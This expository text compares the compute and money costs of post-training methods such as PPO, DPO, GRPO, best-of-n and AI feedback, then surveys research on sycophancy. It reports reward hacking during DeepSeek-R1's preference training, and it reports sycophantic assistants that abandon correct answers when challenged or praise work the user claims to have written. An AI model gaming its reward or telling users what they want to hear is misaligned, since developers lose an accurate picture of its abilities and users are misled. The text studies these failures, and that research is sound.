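DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes unusually detailed costs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost about $10,000 of the $5.576 million total.

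DeepSeek then trained two reasoning models from the same pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, which had no supervised stage, took 101,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. R1, which combined supervised and reinforcement learning, took 41,000 GPU hours, plus 5,000 to create its supervised data. The total cost was $294,000.

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's budget for training after pretraining had grown to more than 10% of the pretraining cost, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The paper gives too little spending at this stage as one reason open models lag behind closed ones on hard tasks. If the pretraining cost means DeepSeek-V3's 2,664,000 GPU hours, the new budget was more than 266,000 GPU hours, over 50 times what DeepSeek-V3 used for the same stage.

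| Model | Training counted | Relative to pretraining | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | RL stage | 1.6% of operations | human preferences |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | everything after pretraining and context extension | 0.2% of chip-hours | at least partly preferences |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL stage | 3.8% of chip-hours | verifiable |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | supervised and RL stages | 1.5% of chip-hours | mostly verifiable |
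| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | everything after pretraining | over 10% of cost | verifiable for reasoning and agent tasks, an AI grader for general tasks |

Little of this growth involved human preferences. R1-Zero learned from rule-based checks of its answers. R1's second round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Even if that round accounted for all 41,000 hours and every step took equally long, those 400 steps would have taken about 9,600 hours, or 0.4% of the pretraining time.

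At least for helpfulness, the preferences also came from a model rather than from people. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, then averaged the four judgements and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, which then generated training data for the final model. Their domains included mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. A last RL stage, lasting thousands of steps, combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, so the 10% figure can't be divided between them. But the specialists' domains suggest that checkable tasks took most of the budget. For general tasks, a language model graded each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

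Other companies have published how many times their RL compute grew, rather than its share of total compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* also gives the tenfold figure for xAI. xAI ran this training on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to refine Grok 4's reasoning. It had earlier used reinforcement learning to make Grok 3 solve problems more accurately, which suggests that the rewards came mainly from checkable answers. RL's share of total compute can't be calculated from a tenfold increase alone, because the starting amount could have been tiny.

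Pretraining has grown too, so even a constant share now represents a much larger run. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active for each token, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports. By the 6N rule, that is

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 112,000 petaflop/s-days. A tenth of this would be enough to pretrain GPT-3 three times.

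Reinforcement learning also takes much more compute than supervised fine-tuning. R1's supervised data was about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on it two or three times. At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, this would take roughly 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours. The rest of R1's 41,000 GPU-hours would then be 17 to 25 times the supervised part. The ratio was smaller for the 9-billion-parameter search agent in *Glasseek* (2026), which took about 240 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage generated only 12,800 answers, so generating and training on each one took about seven minutes of GPU time.

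### From operations to money

Counting operations makes reinforcement learning look cheaper than it is, because developers pay for chips by the hour and the RL stage uses less of each chip's capacity. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Their formula is

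cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They use the H800's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, they assume utilisation of 15% to 35%. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and they do not explain the difference.

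The choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose pretraining takes 10²⁴ operations, the RL stage takes a tenth as many, and each chip costs $2 an hour:

| Run | Operations | Utilisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10²⁴ | 15–35% | $1.6–3.7 million |
| RL stage, range in the main text | 10²³ | 5–20% | $0.3–1.1 million |
| RL stage, range in the appendix | 10²³ | 1–10% | $0.6–5.6 million |

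If the geometric mean of each range is typical, the RL stage takes 23% as much computing time as pretraining with the first range and 72% as much with the second. The lower range is plausible for long answers, given the low utilisation that Zhao and colleagues measured during generation. Training on the finished answers is more efficient, which raises the average utilisation for the whole stage.

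InstructGPT's 1.6% is a share of operations, while R1-Zero's 3.8% is a share of chip-hours, which also count unused capacity. Converted with the typical values above, R1-Zero's share of operations would be between 0.5% and 1.7%, about the same as InstructGPT's or lower. The apparent growth from InstructGPT to R1-Zero may therefore come mostly from the change of measure. The later growth to over 10% is much too large to explain this way.

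### Experiments and repeated runs

The cost of a final run leaves out the work needed to choose its settings. DeepSeek's $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 excludes earlier research and all trial runs. Denain and Wu estimate how much this matters at three companies by comparing the cost of final training runs with total spending on research computing:

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
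|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. On these figures, total spending on research computing was four to ten times the spending on final runs. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the estimated cost of a video model, Hailuo 02, which ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, although the total still includes the research costs for those models.

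Final runs in this analysis include pretraining and later stages, so the results do not show how much RLHF experiments cost. There is some reason to expect a higher multiple for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the theory for this stage is less developed, so the team had to run each stage several times to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at the $2 an hour they assume. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of compute than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

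Even a short trial takes a lot of compute when the model is very large. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), one RL step on DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 50 minutes on 512 Huawei Ascend chips, or about 427 chip-hours. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about 427,000. The researchers built a smaller version by removing many of the model's experts, which are sub-networks that each handle part of its work. Each step then took 12 minutes on 64 chips, which reduced the chip-hours by a factor of 33. The smaller version helps developers find the causes of failed runs, but they still need the full model to train the final product.

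### The price of human judgements

For ordinary RLHF, human labels can cost more than the computation. Lambert's estimate of $100,000 to $1 million for a preference-data budget is 10 to 100 times what DeepSeek spent on chips for all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training. InstructGPT's RL run would cost about $15,000 to $58,000 on H800s at $2 an hour, using Denain and Wu's method and the utilisation in their main text. With the utilisation range in their appendix, it would cost $29,000 to $290,000. The lower figures are more realistic, since most of the run was ordinary next-token prediction.

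Developers can reuse labels, but not rollouts, in later runs. However, a longer RL stage may need new labels as well as more chips, because it moves the policy further from the answers the labellers compared.

### What more spending buys

With a reward learned from preferences, more RL compute can make the model worse. Gao and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed this with a simulated human judge, and DeepSeek had the same problem when training R1. The score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. DeepSeek kept the preference-based part of training short because it found that more steps could lead to this kind of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

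The second round of reinforcement learning improved R1 on tests of user preference. Its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, but only from 78.1 to 79.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A language model judges the answers in both preference tests. DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect judgements for the reward model, so some of the gain probably comes from training for that type of judge.

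Verifiable rewards allow much longer runs. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve with RL compute, including one run of 100,000 hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and regularly measured how often the model solved those. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

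R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

Some technical choices changed the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Methods that looked better in short runs sometimes did worse in long ones, so it is risky to choose a method from short trials. Fitting the whole curve to early results reduces this risk.

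*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most projects never train long enough to reach the flat part of the curve. Several recent papers use a simpler formula instead, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both formulas fit observed results almost perfectly (R² above 0.99 on average). The difference appears only in longer runs. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 hours. A constant-gain formula that matches the S-curve from 1,000 to 4,000 hours then predicts:

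| GPU-hours | S-curve | Constant gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 53% |
| 16,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 64,000 | 59% | 73% |

The two formulas' predictions differ by only one point at 8,000 hours but by 14 at 64,000. In tests of both formulas, predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, and those for coding and planning were less reliable. The predictions are therefore weak evidence about the tenfold increases in compute that companies have reported.

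Philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) gives poor returns even before it reaches a ceiling, an argument that Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises and replies to. Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100² = 10,000 times as much RL compute.

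Epoch AI considers this estimate too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and the charts contain few points. Better methods can also make the line steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, their best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, although at much lower compute than o1 used. If the slope for o1 doubled, the required increase would fall from 10,000 times to 100 times, the same as for inference compute, which is used to answer questions after training. Without rounding, the approximate scores above give an increase of about 4,300 times instead of 10,000.

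Ord's other concern is that reinforcement learning improves results largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning has this effect, and that using more compute per answer is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it disputes that the extra cost will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another in December. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks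 may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other uses.

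## Cheaper ways to train on preferences

Several cheaper methods do without PPO's critic, reward model, reference model or new answers, or replace the human labels behind the reward model.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers, needs no critic, no reference model and no further training. If the chat model and the reward model have N parameters each, the cost is

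n × (2N + 2N) = 4nN operations per answer token

An ordinary answer takes 2N, so with n = 16 every reply takes 32 times as much arithmetic. PPO's extra computation ends with training, but this method's is repeated whenever someone asks a question.

The gains also shrink as n grows. On average, the best of 4 answers scores higher than 80% of what the model might write, the best of 16 higher than 94%, and the best of 64 higher than 98%. On hard problems, large numbers can still pay off if a program can check the answers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model competitive programming problems and counted those it solved at least once:

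| Attempts per problem | Supervised model | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 21.4% |

Best-of-n would give these results with a perfect checker. After PPO, 100 attempts solved more problems than 1,000 attempts had before, so training reduced the compute needed for each later use more than tenfold.

Rejection sampling moves the extra computation of best-of-n into training. The developer generates n answers to each prompt, keeps the best and fine-tunes the model on it, which takes 4nN + 6N operations per token of the answer kept. With n = 10 that is 46N, nearly eight times as much as fine-tuning on an existing answer. Since the model doesn't change while generating answers, the developer can produce them all in large, efficient batches. However, the model trains on only a tenth of its output, and the training doesn't directly make the nine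 rejected answers less probable.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons with neither a reward model nor new answers. They started from the formula for π*, the ideal policy under the KL penalty, and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x), the constant that makes the ideal policy's probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible answer and therefore intractable, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, and replacing π* with the policy in training, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation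 (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here y_w is the answer that the labeller preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss depends only on the probabilities that two models assign to answers already in the dataset. Each model can compute these in a single pass, so the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. β times the policy's log-ratio serves as the reward, so no separate reward model is needed.

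Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected answer's to −1, the difference is 3. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.1 × 3) = 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. As with a reward model, pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly produce the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

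DPO takes 8N operations per answer token, 6N to train the policy and 2N to run the reference model, while PPO takes 20N. *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) gets the same figure for DPO, counting 16 operations per parameter for a preferred and a rejected token together. With 70 billion parameters, DPO needs 1,260 GB of memory, half of PPO's 2,520 GB. The saving in time is probably larger, because DPO doesn't have to generate answers token by token during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the training cost of PPO at 4 to 8 times that of the simpler methods.

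The main weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as 2 and −1, although in the first case the preferred answer is only about a third as likely as it was under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that no labeller has seen. Xu and colleagues give an example with three answers, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%. The training data contains one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, even if the policy then gives the third answer 90%. PPO's objective rules this out because the KL penalty would be infinite.

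Real language models don't give answers a probability of exactly zero, so the example overstates the danger. But in a small experiment with eight possible answers per prompt, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. They also prove that any policy PPO could reach by exploiting a flawed reward model minimises DPO's loss too. DPO trains on the same comparisons, so it can pick up the same labeller biases, including any preference for agreeable answers.

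### Replacing the critic with other answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) keep the reward model and the new answers but drop the critic, which estimates the reward to expect. Instead, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and their rewards provide that estimate.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide. If four answers to one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, their average is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.37.

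| Reward | Reward minus average | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.07 | −0.53 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

For the last answer, RLOO gives 1.2 − (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that RLOO's advantages always equal the second column multiplied by G / (G − 1), where G is the number of answers. With four answers, that factor is 4/3. The division is therefore the practical difference between the methods.

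Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Rewards of 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61 produce the same advantages, −1 and 1, as rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, even though a gap of 0.01 in a learned reward may be noise. Lambert explains that the division also gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, but then a rare success on a hard question counts for less.

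If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Training with DPO on mathematics problems has the same difficulty, because it needs one right and one wrong answer to each problem. When Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, they had to skip roughly half the problems in each batch.

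Developers who drop the critic also lose its estimates for individual tokens. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a false sentence in an otherwise good answer more probable along with the rest. But these developers don't have to train a critic, and Lambert says research has not established best practices for training one.

The table compares the costs when all models have the same number of parameters:

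| Method | Operations per answer token | Memory for 70-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20N | 2,520 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO | 12N | 1,400 GB |
| DPO on new answers scored by a reward model | 12N | 1,400 GB |
| DPO on stored comparisons | 8N | 1,260 GB |
| Rejection sampling | 4N per answer written, plus 6N for the one kept | 1,120 GB |

GRPO and RLOO need several answers per prompt, but they don't have to increase the total number of answers. A batch of 512 answers can cover 128 prompts with four answers each, instead of 512 prompts with one each. The policy still has to generate every answer, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a survey of training systems, concludes that this step takes the most compute in any method that trains on new answers.

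### AI feedback

AI feedback saves money on labels, not on the training algorithm. Sarr bases an estimate of the saving on a Meta project in which a 70-billion-parameter model produced its own training data. The model wrote about 5,500 prompts, wrote four answers to each and judged every answer. This took roughly 49,000 calls to the model and produced 10,906 comparisons. Sarr estimates the total cost at $280, or 2.6 cents per comparison, and the price of a human comparison at 30 to 67 cents.

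The $280 includes $136 for training, which a project with human labels would also pay. The other $144 covers writing and judging the answers, or 1.3 cents per comparison. But Sarr assumes that the chips run as efficiently during generation as in pretraining, at about 43% of an A100's peak. At the 9% that Zhao and colleagues measured during generation with a full batch, each comparison would cost about 6 cents, still a fifth of the lowest human price. The gap would be wider for specialist subjects, where Sarr estimates that experts charge $5 to $50 per comparison.

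These figures compare the prices of labels, not their quality. Checking whether a model's judgements match people's still takes some human labels, and Sarr recommends using human effort to train and validate the judge model.

### Comparisons of DPO and PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned PPO, so they tuned it more carefully. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers each round and a reward model or a set of tests labels them.

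| Test | Model | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, average score from a separate reward model | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers | Llama 2, 7 billion | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems | Code Llama, 34 billion | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competitive programming problems | Code Llama, 34 billion | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

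On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%. In the safety test, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

PPO's lead depended heavily on its settings. With a batch of 64 answers and none of the team's improvements, PPO cut the score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. DPO's score of zero on the hardest problems looks more like a failed run than a general limit of the method, since the model had begun to write meaningless code.

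To separate the effect of new answers from the effect of the algorithm, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same DPO loss and source of rewards, changing only how often the latest policy generated the answers. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the results, and for chat, where a learned reward model scored the answers. GPT-4o judged the models' answers on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

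| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, answer-writing model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, answer-writing model updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on new answers improved results on every test, while the choice between DPO and GRPO made little consistent difference. In mathematics, updating the answer-writing model only every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step (58.9), but the same interval made chat training unstable. The chat scores call for some caution because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues accounted for length when they chose which version to test, and AlpacaEval also corrects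 for it.

Results from smaller models are less clear. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of new problems, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, at 34.0% to 32.5%. On harder competition problems, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the lead on school problems may come from learning the required answer format. Li did not test GRPO on the larger models.

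Changes to DPO's formula mattered less. Li tested 20 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than the original. SimPO, which also drops the reference model, scored 11.5 points lower than DPO. But at 7 billion parameters SimPO came first, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%, so a ranking at one size is a poor guide to another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most developers.

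The choice of data may matter more than the choice of algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a study by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

### Whether new answers are worth their cost

In theory, new answers should not help at all, because everything the developer knows about people's preferences is already in the comparisons. The policy's own output adds no information about those preferences, and a reward model can lose information but not add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the optimisation is exact and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

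RLHF often does better than DPO in practice, and Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging an answer is easier than writing one. A fairly simple reward model may be enough to recognise a good summary, and a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train it. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that do well under some simple reward, while DPO has the harder task of finding a good policy directly from the same comparisons. They tested several explanations on summarisation and found the most support for this one, though they could not rule out that others contribute. If they are right, generating new answers during training should help less on tasks where a good answer is as hard to recognise as it is to write.

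Lanchantin and colleagues provide the best evidence that new answers are worth generating, because they held the loss, the model and the rewards fixed. Their gains on the chat benchmarks are also far larger than the differences between versions of DPO. But they used a single model, and their results weaken the case for new answers at every update. Occasional updates gave most of the benefit in chat and all of it in mathematics, and they let developers generate answers in large batches while training continues, as in asynchronous training.

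The benefit of generating new answers during training depends on a reward that stays accurate on those answers. A developer who has good comparisons but no reliable reward model therefore has much less reason to generate them.

### What open projects chose

Recent open projects, including *Rufus-Air*, have trained on new answers instead. According to Lambert, DeepSeek used GRPO, which also trains on new answers, for both DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

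By contrast, the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) found that PPO did no better than DPO on Bielik, a Polish language model with 11 billion parameters. Its developers built a Polish reward model and tried PPO with it, but settled on DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. This addresses the weakness of DPO described above, and it helps most when the two answers differ by only a few words. A weak reward model or unsuitable settings could explain PPO's result, given how much Xu and colleagues' scores changed with tuning.

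*StatLLaMA* (2026), a report on a model specialised in statistics, describes how the developers tried GRPO, then switched to DPO to avoid training a reward model and running complex reinforcement learning updates. Their best model overall combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO.

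## Agreeable answers and whether human feedback increases them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A model trained on human choices can learn any preference the labellers share, and people often like to hear that they are right. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to RLHF, but some forms of it appear before any training on preferences.

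### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" comes from an ancient Greek term that combines "fig" and "to show". Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that its historical meaning, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes human motives. For language models, sycophancy is defined by a pattern in the answers and does not require a motive. To look for it, researchers can ask a model the same question twice with the same evidence, changing only what the user seems to believe or want. A shift in the model's judgement toward that belief or preference is a sign of sycophancy.

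Politeness changes the wording of an answer but not the judgement in it. For example, a model can kindly tell a beginner that a proof is wrong. Hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, need not depend on the user's views, since a model may invent the same court case for everyone who asks.

A model may agree with a user's false claim because it lacks the right information, which can look like sycophancy. For example, a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will agree with a user who thinks so. Researchers therefore check how the model answers when the user gives no opinion. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this with false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They tested Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with supervised training on instructions. All but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every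 time when the user gave no opinion, but all the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum.

Sometimes a model should change its answer, because the user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives its own answer a 60% chance of being right, and a user who is right 80% of the time prefers the other. The model's answer now has a probability of

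(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%

so the model should switch. If it had started at 99%, the result would be 96%, and it should keep its answer. A model that gives way equally often in both situations is not weighing evidence.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model apologised and changed its answer to India. The user had given no reason, so this fits the definition of sycophancy. If the first answer had been wrong, the same change could have been an improvement. SycEval, a benchmark that challenges models' answers, counts changes from right to wrong as regressive sycophancy and changes from wrong to right as progressive sycophancy.

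A second case is a model that praises a weak poem because the user says they wrote it. Praise alone is little evidence of this, because the model may praise every poem. A test must compare responses to the same poem with and without the claim of authorship, and distinguish a kinder tone from a more favorable assessment of the poem's quality.

Agreeable answers are harder to identify in personal quarrels, because the model gets only one side's account and there may be no correct verdict. ELEPHANT, a benchmark for "social sycophancy", addresses this with 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing the same dispute from both sides. If a model clears the writer in both versions, its verdict depends on who is writing rather than on the facts. However, the test requires the model to say whether the writer is at fault, and in some quarrels nobody is.

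These behaviors may not share a cause. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three hypothesized modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from its 14th layer onward. A change in one kind of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of a change in another.

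### Agreement with opinions before RLHF

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an influential early study by Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often models agree with users. Each prompt introduced a user with a short biography and an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then offered two answers, one of which matched the user's view. Agreement rose steeply with size in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Models without RLHF also tended to agree with the user.

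Later accounts of the paper differ on how RLHF affected sycophancy. Wei and colleagues write in one place that RLHF increased sycophancy, and in another that it sometimes increased sycophancy and did not reduce it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) write in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that RLHF neither added nor removed the behavior. If any of these accounts is right, RLHF cannot have been the only source of sycophancy.

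Wei and colleagues used the same questions to test Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. This may be because larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's biography. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, also raised agreement in every model, by an average of 26.0% for the smallest. The researchers suggest that the training examples did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

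OpenAI's pretrained models behaved differently. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tested them on the questions about language research in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). The model called davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and its successor davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would mean that the user's opinion had no effect. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the pretrained GPT-4. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

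Perez suggested that the two analyses might differ because one averaged probabilities and the other counted which answer was more probable. When nostalgebraist repeated the calculation Perez's way, the results hardly changed. Small changes to the prompt did not explain the difference either. Another commenter proposed that a pretrained model's agreement depends on the kinds of conversation in its training text, since people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others. Both results could then be right, but this explanation is still a guess.

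### Four behaviors in five assistants

Sharma and colleagues used more ordinary requests instead of multiple-choice questions about opinions. They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, all trained on human feedback.

| Behavior | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | Comment on a mathematics solution, an argument or a poem that the user likes, dislikes, wrote or did not write | More positive comments when the user liked or wrote the text, more negative ones when the user disliked it |
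| Giving in to a challenge | Answer a question, then respond to "Are you sure?" | Correct answers often changed, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Biased answers | Answer a question after the user tentatively suggests an answer | A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and GPT-4 the most robust |
| Repeating a mistake | Analyse a famous poem that the user attributes to the wrong poet | Frequent use of the wrong name without a correction |

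The poem test included only poems whose authors the assistants could name when asked, so ignorance doesn't explain their errors. In one prompt, the user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. In the challenge test, assistants gave up correct answers even when they had stated high confidence in them.

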